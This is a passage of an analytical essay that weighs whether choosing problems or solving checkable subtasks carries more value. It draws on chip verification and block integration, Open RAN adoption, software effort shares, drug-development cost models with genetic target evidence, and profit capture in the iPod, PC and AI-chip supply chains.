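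Delays are a better measure of what these faults cost than the price of new masks. SemiAnalysis says that Intel first powered on its Ice Lake server chip in December 2018 and launched it in April 2021, after six revisions. By mid-2022 Intel had made 12 versions of the next chip, Sapphire Rapids, and still hadn't finished it. Nvidia often took less than a year from first power-on to launch. SemiAnalysis blames Intel's verification, but a reader replied that Sapphire Rapids contains many kinds of specialised unit, whereas the best single-purpose chips repeat simple elements, which makes them cheap to verify. If the reader is right, the choice of architecture caused much of the cost that an accountant would record as verification.

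### Reused blocks and the cost of joining them

Most of a chip's design is usually reused. Drako (2013), in *New data from 372 engineers and managers surveyed on real IP reuse*, reported that engineers expected reused blocks to make up 68% of their designs, excluding memory. Companies had developed almost two-thirds of those blocks themselves, so about a quarter of a typical design came from outside suppliers. The survey is old, and IC Manage, which paid for it, sells software for managing designs and reused blocks.

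Licence fees are easy to find. In their model, Khazraee and colleagues put the fees for a 16nm chip at $875,000 for the two blocks that connect it to its memory and $900,000 for the two that connect it to the rest of the computer. They call validating someone else's block a "significant cost", but include it in the labour total without a separate figure.

Jim Feldhan, the president of Semico Research, says in Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *SoC Market Forecasted to Grow to $250B by 2027* that making blocks from different vendors work together takes substantial extra time and money. He says the cost is rising because designs are more complex and use more blocks. Modularity has not removed the cost of integration in chip design, and may have increased it by encouraging companies to use more parts.

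Suppliers have responded by selling blocks that they have already joined. Arm, which licenses processor designs, does some of the integration and testing that its customers used to repeat for each chip. An Arm manager told Semiconductor Engineering that this saved one customer 80 engineer-years on a high-end chip. He didn't give the total engineering time, so the percentage saved is unknown, and he had a product to sell. But the example suggests that once a supplier has joined and tested a common group of blocks, the group can become a larger block with one interface, and customers pay for the integration only through the licence.

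### Open RAN

Mobile networks offer a rough natural experiment in opening interfaces. A radio access network (RAN) consists of the radios on an operator's masts and the computers, called basebands, that process their signals. Operators have usually bought a closed system from one manufacturer. Open RAN is an industry effort to standardise the interfaces so that operators can combine equipment from several suppliers. If most of the value lay in the parts, one might expect specialist suppliers to enter the market, as they did in computing after System/360.

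So far, operators have adopted the open interfaces much faster than they have mixed suppliers. Omdia's *Open RAN Operator Survey 2026* (2026), conducted in December 2025 and January 2026, found that 13% of the operators surveyed were deploying the open architecture in their working networks and another 27% were following its principles in planning future networks. It also found that large networks combining many suppliers were still uncommon. Analysys Mason's *Open Network Index* (2026) reports that 24% of operators had adopted Open RAN equipment from a single supplier, up from 16% in 2025, while the share using several suppliers stayed at 8%.

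The market-research firm Dell'Oro has accordingly lowered its forecast for the market share of networks with several suppliers in 2030 from between 5% and 10% to less than 5%, according to Signal Integrity Journal's *Open RAN Forecast Revised Up* (2026). Dell'Oro expects most operators to keep buying radios and basebands from the same company, according to ISE Magazine's *Open RAN Shifts Toward Interface Standardization as Multi-Vendor RAN Remains Subdued*.

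Integration is a large part of the explanation. The Institute for Telecommunication Sciences, a US government laboratory that combined such equipment itself, concluded in *Lessons Learned from ITS Open RAN System Integration* (2025) that getting different vendors' subsystems to work together is both the key to Open RAN and its greatest challenge. According to Kirby's *Open RAN*, integration can make such a network slower and more expensive to build than one from a single vendor because the hardware and software are harder to combine, somebody has to support the network afterwards, few companies are experienced integrators, and it is unclear who is responsible when something fails.

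Operators handle integration in different ways. Vodafone wanted Open RAN in 30% of its European network by 2030 and published its own plan for sharing support among several suppliers. Some operators lead the integration themselves, while 1&1 in Germany hired Rakuten Mobile, a Japanese operator, to do it. RCR Wireless, which describes these arrangements, calls putting the network back together one of the main recurring questions for Open RAN. Rakuten's contract shows that operators will now pay for integration as a separate service, but it doesn't show what share of a network's price integration makes up. Operators publish adoption plans more readily than integration bills, so most of the evidence on cost is statements that it is higher or lower.

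A 2020 opinion piece in RCR Wireless argued instead that integration was always part of building a mobile network, but the single vendor included it in the package, so Open RAN only made the work visible. If so, the price of the parts in the old networks included a hidden integration cost. The growth of single-supplier Open RAN fits this explanation, because operators who choose it get open interfaces but still leave the vendor to make everything work.

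Other explanations fit the same figures. TelecomLead's *Open RAN in 2026* reports that integrating several vendors' equipment often raises deployment costs, and that switching vendors causes delays and new integration problems. But operators mentioned cost far less often than performance and stability, and some worried about whether the smaller suppliers would survive, since well-known ones had failed. An operator might therefore choose a single supplier even if integration were free.

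Operators can also benefit from an open interface without using it. Fierce Network's *Is open RAN going to survive, or not?* (2025) reports that operators gave the choice of several vendors as their main reason for adopting Open RAN. A former UScellular employee said in the article that leverage in negotiations was key to cutting costs. An operator that buys everything from one company can bargain harder if it could replace the radios later. In Baldwin and Clark's terms, it has paid for an option that it may never exercise. A low share of mixed networks therefore doesn't prove that opening the interfaces had little value.

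### Software and large systems

Brooks's rule of thumb in *The Mythical Man-Month* allots a third of a software project's schedule to planning, a sixth to coding, a quarter to testing components and early versions of the system, and a quarter to testing the whole system. Coding and the first round of tests therefore take five-twelfths of the schedule, or 42%. An AI that delivered certified components instantly would have shortened such a project by at most that much, making it about 1.7 times as fast.

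Barry Boehm, an engineer at the American defence contractor TRW, published more detailed figures in *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), which introduced his cost model COCOMO. The table shows two extremes, a small program that a team writes for a familiar setting and a very large program that has to run inside demanding equipment.

| Share of effort | 2,000 instructions, familiar setting | 512,000 instructions, demanding equipment |
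|---|---|---|
| Overall design | 16% | 18% |
| Detailed design, coding and tests of single units | 68% | 48% |
| Integration and test | 16% | 34% |

Planning and requirements add another 6% to 8%. The share for overall design, which is closest to architecture, hardly changes as programs get bigger and more constrained, while the share for integration and testing doubles. This agrees with Brooks's claim that combinations of parts cause most of the trouble in large systems. But the figures come from a time when programmers had far fewer automatic tests and ready-made components. They also describe how projects divided their effort, not how much that effort achieved.

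Systems engineering covers the requirements, architecture, integration and testing of complex systems such as aircraft and weapons. In a 2013 doctoral thesis, Eric Honour compared about fifty development programmes and estimated that a typical one did best when it spent about 14% of its total cost on systems engineering. He estimated that a programme at the median would have saved about $3.50 for each extra dollar spent on it. If that is right, companies spend too little on this work, and its share of the budget understates its value.

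Joseph Elm and Dennis Goldenson (2012) surveyed 148 projects, mostly in defence, for the Software Engineering Institute and the National Defense Industrial Association. Among the projects that reported the least systems engineering, 15% did well on budget, schedule and technical requirements, compared with 24% in the middle group and 57% among those that reported the most.

Neither study can separate the effect of systems engineering from the effect of good management, because competent organisations probably do more systems engineering and also do better in other ways. In Elm and Goldenson's survey, the same respondents usually described both the work and the outcome. The studies also don't separate work that can be checked from work that can't. Planning, requirements, verification and architecture had the strongest links with success in the survey, and machines already do some verification.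 Better tests might therefore help as much as hiring more architects.

### Which costs a machine could check

The surveys did not cover whether a machine could check each kind of work, so the last column of the table is a judgement. An item counts as partly checkable if a program can confirm important properties of the result but not everything the buyer cares about. The table leaves out masks because a company buys them from a manufacturer, and certified engineering can save money on them only by reducing respins.

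| Cost item | What the figures show | Can a machine check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the product and its architecture | 16% to 18% of software effort for overall design; under 35% of the IBS chip estimate | No, except for choices that people can score with a formula |
| Writing specifications | Usually counted with other work; a common source of flaws | No, although programs can find contradictions |
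| Designing digital blocks | At most about 25% of design and verification engineers' time | Yes |
| Verifying single blocks | An unknown part of the other 75% | Yes |
| Laying out the circuit | Priced by the number of gates | Yes, for timing and manufacturing rules |
| Designing analogue circuits | Respins in nearly half of small designs | Partly |
| Fitting in reused blocks | Substantial and rising, with no reliable total | Partly |
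| Verifying the whole chip | An unknown part of the same 75% | Partly |
| Testing the finished chip | Respins in 95% of projects in 2026 | Partly |
| Writing the chip's software | 43% of the IBS estimate | Partly |
| Integrating and testing large programs | 16% to 34% of effort | Partly |
| Joining network equipment from several suppliers | A major barrier to Open RAN | Partly |
| Supporting a mixed network and taking responsibility for it | Included in integration contracts | No |

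The table gives two reasons to doubt that expensive integration means most of a project's value is uncheckable. Much of the spending labelled verification or integration goes on single blocks, and a program could at least partly check much of the remaining work. For example, programs already check whether signals in a circuit layout arrive on time and whether the factory can print the shapes. Engineers testing a new chip rerun many tests from the previous generation and write new ones only for what has changed. Engineers have also built tools that check the configuration of a whole computer network against stated rules.

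Running tests on a machine gives weaker assurance than a certificate, though, because a simulation covers only the cases somebody thought of, while a proof covers every case in the specification. Ashish Darbari, who runs the chip-verification firm Axiomise, told Semiconductor Engineering that teams may generate 10,000 or 100,000 test inputs without anyone asking about the boundary conditions. His engineers find such errors in the first two or three weeks of project after project, because the designers had run out of time. He makes his living from finding these errors, but his point favours an AI limited to certified subtasks, since it implies that some expensive late faults were checkable all along and companies couldn't afford the labour.

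A machine's ability to check work also doesn't mean that a machine can do the work for free. To prove that a chip never loses data when two blocks send it at once, somebody has to think of that case or write a requirement general enough to cover it. Specifications for whole-chip behaviour might cost proportionally more than those for single blocks, because they have to describe the firmware, the workload and the power supply as well as the circuit.

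Some integration costs would remain even with perfect specifications. If calls started to drop in a network with four suppliers, the operator would need one company that had agreed to find the fault and pay for the repair, even if each supplier held a valid certificate for its own equipment.

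## Whether choosing the problem matters more than solving it in drug development

Drug development allows a more direct test than chips or phone networks, because companies record which problem they chose and regulators decide whether the solution works. Most drugs work by attaching to a *target*, usually a protein, and changing what it does in the body. A company chooses a target, designs a molecule that acts on it, and tests the molecule in animals and then in people. Phase I trials mainly test safety in a few dozen people. Phase II trials test whether the drug seems to work in up to a few hundred patients, and phase III trials compare it with existing treatment or a placebo in hundreds or thousands. If choosing the problem matters more than solving it, drugs aimed at well-chosen targets should succeed much more often than equally well-made drugs aimed at other targets.

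### Choices and subtasks

The first five rows of the table are choices and the rest are subtasks. The times are rough.

| Decision or task | What shows whether it is right | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Which disease to treat | Health benefits and sales after approval | Ten years or more |
| Which target to act on | Mostly phase II trials | Several years |
| Which type of molecule, such as a pill or an antibody | Laboratory tests of whether it can reach the target, then trials | Months to years |
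| Which patients to enrol | The trial itself | Years |
| Which measurement decides whether the trial succeeded | Regulators can accept it in advance, but only later data show whether it reflects patients' health | Months to years |
| A molecule that binds to the target | A binding test in a laboratory | Days |
| A molecule that dissolves | A solubility measurement | Days |
| A molecule that chemists can make | Making it | Weeks |
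| A molecule that is safe at a useful dose | Tests on cells and animals, then phase I | Months to years |

A laboratory can measure how tightly a molecule binds without trusting whoever designed it, so the measurement serves as a certificate, though it is less reliable than a proof checker. According to *DrugGym* (Retchin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the available tests and predictive models are inaccurate and noisy, and a typical project may make and test thousands of compounds before it meets its goals. A certified-subtasks-only AI could reduce that number by proposing better compounds, but it couldn't supply similar evidence that blocking a protein will help people with a disease. Phase II trials fail more often than trials in other phases, mostly because the drug doesn't work. *Managing risks in drug discovery* attributes this mainly to poorly tested targets and laboratory models that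 predict patients' responses badly.

### The cost of one approval

Because most candidates fail, the cost of one approved drug includes the cost of the failures. Paul, Mytelka, Dunwiddie and colleagues (2010), in *How to improve R&D productivity*, built a model of this at the drugmaker Eli Lilly. They divided development into eight stages. If C is what a stage costs for one project and p is the chance that a project gets through it, then

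cost per approval = C₁/(p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈) + C₂/(p₂ × … × p₈) + … + C₈/p₈

Each stage's cost is divided by the chance of getting through that stage and all the later ones, because that chance determines how many projects must enter the stage to produce one approval.

The table below uses Paul and colleagues' success rates, as listed by Kimmitt and Vieira (2020) in *Time and Success Rate of Pharmaceutical R&D*. The costs per project come from the UK's Office of Health Economics, which based them on confidential company surveys from 2002 and 2003, and Instrument Business Outlook gives them in 2011 prices. These costs start with animal tests, so the cost of discovery has to be estimated. *Accelerating Therapeutics for Opportunities in Medicine* puts the work before human trials at about a third of development costs, which would make discovery about $230 million per approval.

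| Stage | Chance of getting through | Projects needed for one approval | Cost per project, $ million | Cost per approval, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery (three stages) | 51% | 24.3 | about 9 | about 230 |
| Animal tests | 69% | 12.4 | 6.5 | 81 |
| Phase I | 54% | 8.6 | 16.0 | 137 |
| Phase II | 34% | 4.6 | 53.9 | 249 |
| Phase III | 70% | 1.6 | 129.3 | 203 |
| Regulator's review | 91% | 1.1 | 29.0 | 32 |

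The total is about $930 million. The Office's own estimate was $1.5 billion, but a third of that was the cost of capital, the return investors could have earned elsewhere. Without it, the estimate is about $1 billion, close to the $930 million total. Paul and colleagues' own total, which also counts the cost of capital, was $1.87 billion in 2011 prices, according to Science-Based Medicine's *What does a new drug cost*.

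If an AI did all the discovery work at no cost, an approval would cost $230 million less, a saving of 25%. If the company instead raised its phase II success rate from 34% to 44%, it would need fewer projects in phase II and every earlier stage, and would save about $160 million, or 17%. On these figures, free discovery saves more, which counts against the claim that choosing the problem matters more than solving it.

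However, discovery includes choosing and testing targets as well as designing molecules. If molecule design is less than about 70% of the cost of discovery, raising phase II success by ten percentage points would save more than making design free. The share may be high. Yu (2012), in *Simulating the drug discovery pipeline*, notes that Paul and colleagues found lead optimisation, in which chemists refine a promising compound, to be a significant part of spending per approval. The table also leaves out the cost of capital. Including it would favour free discovery, because companies spend money on discovery first.

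Bender and Cortés-Ciriano (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, concluded that changes in clinical success rates would have the greatest effect. The difference depends partly on what one compares. Cutting the cost of discovery by a fifth would save $46 million, while cutting phase II failures by a fifth, from 66% to 53%, would save about $195 million. So a small improvement in choosing the problem is worth more than a small improvement in designing the drug. But AI might make design almost free, while nobody expects phase II failures to disappear. Szalay, in a report for the OECD, finds that cutting failures by a fifth at every step would halve the cost of a project, but the costs in the table give a saving of a little over a third.

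Estimates of phase II success have varied widely since 2010. Kimmitt and Vieira list 25% for 2015 to 2017 from a group of about 30 companies. They also list 49% from a much larger study, which counted a drug as passing phase II if it reached phase III, even when the records showed no phase II trial. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion*, from 2026, gives an industry-wide rate of 29%. The next table changes only the phase II success rate.

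| Phase II success rate | Cost per approval, $ million | Saving if discovery is free | Saving from ten more points in phase II |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,180 | 310 | 270 |
| 29% | 1,050 | 270 | 210 |
| 34% (Paul and colleagues) | 930 | 230 | 160 |
| 49% | 720 | 160 | 80 |

The lower the success rate, the closer the value of raising it by ten percentage points comes to the value of free discovery. At the two lowest rates, free molecule design would be worth more than that increase only if it removed more than about four-fifths of the cost of discovery.

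### Genetic evidence for a target

The model can't show whether better choices would add ten points. Genetics provides some evidence, because an unusual version of a gene may raise or lower the activity of its protein throughout a person's life. If people who carry that version also get a disease more often or less often than others, a drug that acts on the protein is more likely to affect the disease.

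In 2015 Nelson and colleagues checked pairs of drug targets and diseases against known links between genes and traits. According to *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics*, they estimated that choosing a target with genetic support could double a drug's chance of success in clinical development. King, Davis and Degner (2019) repeated the analysis with newer data in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* and found that genetic support more than doubled the rate of approval where it was clear which gene was responsible.

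Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, used a much larger set of genetic data. They combined 29,476 pairs of a target and a disease, from a database of drug programmes started since 2000, with 81,939 links between a gene and a trait. They counted a pair as supported if the target's gene was linked to a trait very similar to the disease, and 7.3% of pairs were. Programmes for supported pairs were 2.6 times as likely as others to get from phase I to the market. The ratio was 3.7 for links from a database of inherited diseases, where researchers usually know which gene is responsible. In most areas of medicine the advantage was largest in phases II and III, when trials test whether a drug works, and smallest in phase I.

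If choosing supported targets raised the cost model's chance of getting from phase I to approval by the same factor, spending on discovery, animal tests and phase I would fall by about $275 million per approval. That is more than free discovery would save, even without counting the savings on failed phase II and phase III trials.

But these studies look back at finished programmes. Researchers found most of the genetic links after the programmes had begun, so the ratio may not hold for companies that choose targets because of a link. King and colleagues did find that the advantage held for later successes when the links came from inherited diseases. Supported targets might also attract better molecules. To test this, Minikel and colleagues compared drugs that had got equally far in their most advanced use, and found that the odds of reaching a later stage were still 82% higher for diseases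 with genetic support. Differences in the quality of the molecules can't easily explain that gap.

A genetic link is still far from guaranteeing a successful drug. In type 2 diabetes, four of the 19 genes behind rare inherited forms are targets of approved drugs. Large population studies have linked 862 genes to the disease, but only seven, including the same four, are targets of approved drugs. The Novartis drug pelacarsen lowers blood levels of lipoprotein(a), a cholesterol carrier that genetic studies had linked to heart disease. But Novartis said in September 2026 that the drug had not reduced heart attacks and strokes in a late-stage trial, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials, aim to improve success*.

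### Better tests or more candidates

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, tried to explain why drugs became more expensive to develop while the tools for finding them improved. The number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold in the 1980s and 1990s, and the cost of testing large collections of compounds against a protein has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s. Yet the research and development cost per new drug, adjusted for inflation, rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010. More cautious regulators and competition from better existing drugs contributed to the rise. Still, the history shows that work on checkable subtasks can become hundreds of times cheaper without lowering the cost of each approved drug.

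In Scannell and Bosley's model, each drug candidate has a true quality and a score from some test, such as its effect on sick mice. The test's *predictive validity* is the correlation ρ between score and true quality. A company keeps only the candidates that score above a threshold, and it can set a higher threshold if it tests more candidates. Scannell and Bosley found that the share of good drugs among those kept often rose more when ρ increased by 0.1 than when the company tested ten times as many candidates. When ρ was very low, testing even thousands of times as many candidates hardly helped.

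Several mediocre tests are a poor substitute for one good test. In one calculation, a tenth of the candidates were good enough and each test passed the top tenth. One test with ρ = 0.9 found one good candidate for every 14 screened. Two tests with ρ = 0.7 found one for every 33, and three with ρ = 0.6 found one for every 70. In both cases, more of the candidates that passed were bad than with the single test.

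Baldwin and Clark's formula for the best of many attempts gives a similar result when adjusted for an imperfect test. At ρ = 0.5, the best-scoring of 1,000 candidates has an expected true value of 0.5 × 3.24 = 1.62 standard deviations. Testing 10,000 candidates would raise this to 1.93, while keeping 1,000 candidates and improving the test to ρ = 0.6 would raise it to 1.94.

Scannell and Bosley's results come from calculations, not from measurements of real tests, and companies seldom know ρ. They also hypothesize that the best tests tend to fall out of use, because a disease with a good test soon has good treatments and companies move on to diseases with worse tests. If they are right, an AI that supplied ten times as many molecules proven to bind would add little wherever binding is a poor predictor of how patients respond. Inventing a better test, which is neither choosing a problem nor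 solving one, would help more.

Some companies now sell simulated trials as a better test. KSL reports that BioinvestGPT, a Copenhagen start-up, shared predictions for several trials with Reuters before the results came out, and had been right in five of six cases, with pelacarsen the one mistake. Someone tossing a coin would get at least five of six right about 11% of the time, so this record is too short to show much.

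### Targets that waited for a molecule

Sometimes companies know the right target for decades but can't make a molecule for it. Researchers found in 1982 that mutations in the RAS family of proteins drive human cancers, and one member, KRAS, became one of the most wanted targets in medicine. But its surface had no obvious pocket for a drug to fit. In 2013 chemists found a pocket next to one common mutation, and in 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first drug that uses it, for lung cancer. For almost 40 years companies had the right target but lacked a molecule that binds to it, and a laboratory can check whether a molecule binds.

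Counts by Minikel and colleagues suggest that this problem is common. Companies had taken only 1.1% of genetically supported gene-disease pairs into human trials. The figure was 44% for cancers paired with kinases, a family of proteins that chemists know how to block. Minikel and colleagues also suggest that genetically supported targets may more often need a drug that makes a protein more active, or an unusual type of molecule, and either is harder to design. An AI that could make a safe molecule for any target might therefore let companies pursue many good targets that they can't pursue today.

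Other figures in the same study show that chemistry isn't the only obstacle. Much of the genetic evidence is recent, and drug programmes that began with it took an average of 13 years to reach their first trial. Minikel and colleagues also examined 1,147 targets that already had a drug in trials and had genetic support for at least one disease. Companies had tried only a third of these targets against any supported disease, and for this group they had pursued unsupported diseases 17 times as often as supported ones. Because the molecules already existed, choosing supported diseases instead would have cost little.

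### Results for AI-designed drugs

By October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). Endpoints News' *After years of hype, the first AI-designed drugs fall short* reports that Exscientia wound down a cancer trial, its partner Sumitomo dropped another AI-designed drug, and a dermatitis drug from BenevolentAI failed.

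City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) describes a more encouraging 2024 analysis, which found that molecules from companies founded on AI had a phase I success rate of 80% to 90%, well above the industry average, but a phase II rate of about 40%, similar to that of other drugs. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, attributes the difference to what the phases test. Phase I mostly tests whether the molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, while phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients. The review cautions that the analysis covered only about 60 molecules in clinical development, which were not a random sample.

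Better molecules would be valuable even if phase II success rates never changed. In the cost model, raising phase I success from 54% to 85% saves about $160 million per approval, the same as raising phase II success by ten percentage points. The saving is closer to $90 million if the usual phase I success rate is about 65%, as several later studies in Kimmitt and Vieira's review found. The AI-designed molecules could also have done well in phase I because their makers chose familiar targets with known risks.

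PYMNTS reports newer phase II success rates of 45% for companies founded on AI and 29% for the industry. In the cost model, a lasting gain of that size would save about $290 million per approval, more than eliminating the entire cost of discovery would. PYMNTS describes the data as limited, though, and these companies often use AI to choose targets as well as to design molecules, so one cannot tell from the figures which kind of work produced the gain. Ren Feng, co-chief executive of the AI drug company Insilico Medicine, told City News Service that AI-developed drugs had not yet shown a higher clinical success rate, mainly because too few had finished late-stage trials.

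The candidate closest to approval, zasocitinib, supports the case for checkable parts. It acts on TYK2, a protein that an approved psoriasis drug already targets, so its makers contributed a new molecule for a proven problem. AIAIAI.FYI expects the FDA's decision in early 2027. But Nimbus, which discovered zasocitinib, used both physics-based simulation and machine learning, and people in the industry disagree about whether the drug counts as AI-discovered.

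Insilico's rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. AI chose its target, a protein called TNIK, and designed the molecule. Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, reports that Insilico went from identifying the target to choosing a candidate in 18 months, compared with three to four years by traditional methods. In a phase IIa trial with 71 patients, published in 2025, lung function improved more at higher doses. City News Service reports that a phase III trial began in 2026 at 47 sites in China. It will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks and should finish at the end of 2029. Since AI both chose the target and designed the molecule, even a clear success would not show which mattered more.

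## Whether profits go to system designers or to makers of parts

Profit is the easiest measure of value to look up, because listed companies have to publish their accounts. It is also the furthest from what a certified-subtasks-only AI would change. In the bakery example, the landlord kept most of the gain from a good street because the baker had nowhere equally good to go. A supplier can be in the landlord's position. Suppose a phone can't work without a certain chip, which costs €2 to make. If five companies make the chip, competition keeps its price near €2. If only one does, it might charge €50 for the same chip.

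### How profit moves along a supply chain

The best-known theory of where profits go comes from Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School. *Skate to where the money will be* (Christensen, 2001) argues that most profit goes to companies that own the *interdependent* links in a supply chain, where engineers have to design everything together because the product isn't good enough yet. At first these are usually the makers of the whole product. Once the product satisfies most customers, companies compete on price, convenience and customisation, and standard interfaces let them buy parts from specialists. Profit then moves to component makers, and further back along the chain if components become standardised too.

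Christensen, Verlinden and Westerman (2002), in *Disruption, disintegration and the dissipation of differentiability*, applied the same reasoning to whether a firm should make its own parts. They concluded that making them helps most when customers want better performance than anyone offers, and tends to be a handicap when products already do more than customers need.

Christensen explained the reasoning in a 2004 talk, which Asymco's *Ten years ago* (2014) reprinted. Standard interfaces limit engineers' choices, so a company that sticks to them cannot make the best possible product. In the early computer industry, no company could compete that way. By Christensen's figures, IBM had 70% of the market and 95% of the profit, while its suppliers earned almost nothing. The personal computer reversed this, and the profit moved to suppliers. IBM bought its processor from Intel and its operating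 system from Microsoft, and kept the assembly. A designer at Compaq who wanted to beat Dell could put in a faster processor or a bigger disk, but Dell could buy the same parts from the same suppliers.

The processor and Windows were parts of a computer, but each was a tightly interdependent system inside, so Christensen did not treat their success as evidence that parts generally earn more than systems. His "law of conservation of modularity" holds that when two layers of a product meet, one has to be standard and adaptable so that designers can optimise the other, and the profit goes to whoever does the optimising. An AI that delivers modules to a fixed specification would be working on the adaptable side, where Christensen expected little profit.

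The theory's predictions have a mixed record. In 2004 Christensen expected handsets to become modular, with profits moving to whoever sold chips and operating systems to a thousand Chinese assemblers. Many phones went that way, but Apple's didn't. As late as 2012 he worried that modular rivals would push the iPhone aside, in remarks quoted in Stratechery's *What Clayton Christensen Got Wrong*. The iPhone has remained very profitable. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, attributes this to ease of use, which he calls "impossible to overshoot", according to Every's *Disrupting Disruption Pt. 2*. If customers never have enough of it, a company that designs the whole phone can keep its advantage indefinitely. This explanation keeps the theory's mechanism but makes the theory less useful for prediction, because people may learn only afterwards which quality customers still wanted more of.

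Profit can also move back towards interdependent design. *The Power of Integrality* describes a firm that made its products less modular and turned a competitive industry into a near-monopoly.

Jacobides, Knudsen and Augier (2006), in *Benefiting from innovation*, gave firms a more active role. They use *industry architecture* to mean the accepted division of work among an industry's firms, which also affects how much each is paid. A firm can profit from this division without doing more of the work itself, and does best when its own contribution is hard to replace while many interchangeable firms compete to supply whatever else its customers need. Intel and Microsoft gained in this way from the many companies competing to make PCs. On this account, part of a firm's profit comes from arranging its industry so that others have to compete, which may add nothing to the product.

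### Who earned what on an iPod

The most detailed evidence about single products comes from Linden, Kraemer and Dedrick, who analyzed two of them. Their 2007 paper, *Who Captures Value in a Global Innovation System*, studied a 30-gigabyte video iPod that sold for $299 in 2005. Apple doesn't publish what it pays suppliers, so they used a "teardown" report, in which analysts dismantle a product, identify its parts and estimate their prices. They measured profit by *gross margin*, the share of a firm's sales left after subtracting the direct cost of what it sold. The firm still has to pay for research, marketing and administration out of what is left.

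They estimated that shops and distributors took $75 of the $299, leaving Apple with a wholesale price of $224. The parts and assembly cost $144, so Apple kept about $80, a gross margin of 36%. They estimated each supplier's gross profit by multiplying the price of its part by the supplier's company-wide gross margin.

| Supplier and contribution | Price to Apple | Supplier's gross margin | Supplier's gross profit |
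|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba, hard drive | $73.39 | 26.5% | $19.45 |
| Toshiba–Matsushita, display | $20.39 | 28.7% | $5.85 |
| Broadcom, video chip | $8.36 | 52.5% | $4.39 |
| PortalPlayer, main control chip | $4.94 | 44.8% | $2.21 |
| Inventec, assembly and testing | $3.70 | 3.0% | $0.11 |

The hard drive made up half of the input cost, and that iPod could not have existed without it. Toshiba was also the only major maker of such small drives when Apple began the project. Yet Apple probably earned at least four times as much from each iPod as Toshiba did. Dedrick, Kraemer and Linden later suggested in *Who profits from innovation in global value chains* that Toshiba's margin on the drive was 20% or less, which would cut its gross profit to under $15. They thought the drive gave Toshiba little leverage because it was a standard part.

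A good margin may be a poor sign of bargaining power, as PortalPlayer's experience shows. Its chip ran the iPod's basic functions, and its operating margin, which is what remains after production costs, research and overheads, was 20%. But the firms that assembled iPods for Apple accounted for 93% of its sales. In 2006 Apple began designing iPods without PortalPlayer's chips, and PortalPlayer struggled and was bought by Nvidia.

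Apple's $80 is also an imperfect measure of the value of architecture. Besides designing the case and controls and deciding how the parts would fit together, Apple wrote the software, ran the only online music shop whose protected songs played on an iPod, and reportedly spent $200 million on advertising in four years. Customers who had bought songs from Apple had a reason to buy another iPod. The accounts don't separate what customers paid for a better product from what they paid to avoid losing their music.

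### Who earned what on a notebook PC

Dedrick and colleagues used the same method on a Hewlett-Packard notebook that sold for $1,399. HP received about $1,189 for each one and spent $856 on parts and assembly, leaving a gross profit of $333, or 28%. Intel and Microsoft supplied inputs worth around 30% of the wholesale price and kept about two-thirds of that, roughly $240 per notebook, as gross profit. But HP had to pay for marketing, support and other overheads out of its share, which left it with a lower operating margin than Intel or Microsoft.

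| Role | iPod | HP notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Company that sells the product | Apple, 11.8% | HP, 4.0% |
| Operating system | Apple's own software | Microsoft, 36.6% |
| Main processor | PortalPlayer, 20.4% | Intel, 31.1% |
| Hard drive | Toshiba, 3.8% | Fujitsu, 3.8% |
| Assembly | Inventec, 3.1% | 2.4% (average of four firms) |

These are margins for whole companies, because suppliers don't publish profits for single products. Apple also sold computers, and Toshiba's products ranged from memory chips to power stations. Apple's 11.8% was almost exactly the average for large electronics firms at the time, so by this measure the iPod was successful but not exceptionally profitable. Dedrick and colleagues also point out that gross margins on iPods and notebooks differed by about nine percentage points, which is small compared with the variation among electronics firms. The gap between Microsoft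 or Intel and HP is far too large to dismiss in the same way.

Intel and Microsoft supplied parts for the notebook, but Dedrick and colleagues regard them as the real integrators of the PC. Intel had moved from processors into the chips around them and even whole circuit boards, and had set many of the standards by which a PC's components connect. Microsoft had added more and more functions to Windows. HP had few important decisions left to make about how the machine worked. In both the notebook and the iPod, then, much of the profit went to firms that controlled the interfaces, whether they designed the whole system or supplied parts of it.

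The assemblers had the lowest gross margins of the manufacturers in both chains. This isn't evidence that integration is worth little, because Apple decided how Inventec would join the parts and could move the work to another factory when it brought out a new model.

In the 2008 version of *Who Profits from Innovation in Global Value Chains*, the same researchers also reported no causal link between a product's architecture and the structure of its industry. The electronics industry could supply integrated and modular products equally well. This counts against a simple version of Christensen's theory, in which a modular product breaks an industry up into specialists, although two kinds of product are a small sample.

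### The AI chip supply chain

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, has a far higher profit margin than Apple had on the iPod. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, $107.6 billion of it from data centres. Its gross margin was 74.8% and its net income $65.3 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Auditors check quarterly figures like these less thoroughly than annual ones.

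With a gross margin of 74.8%, Nvidia spent about $29 billion on the goods it sold, including what it paid the factories that made its chips, the memory makers and its other suppliers. Even if those suppliers had no costs of their own, they would have earned only a third as much as Nvidia's gross profit of roughly $87 billion. By comparison, Apple's gross profit on the iPod was a little over half of what it paid for parts and assembly.

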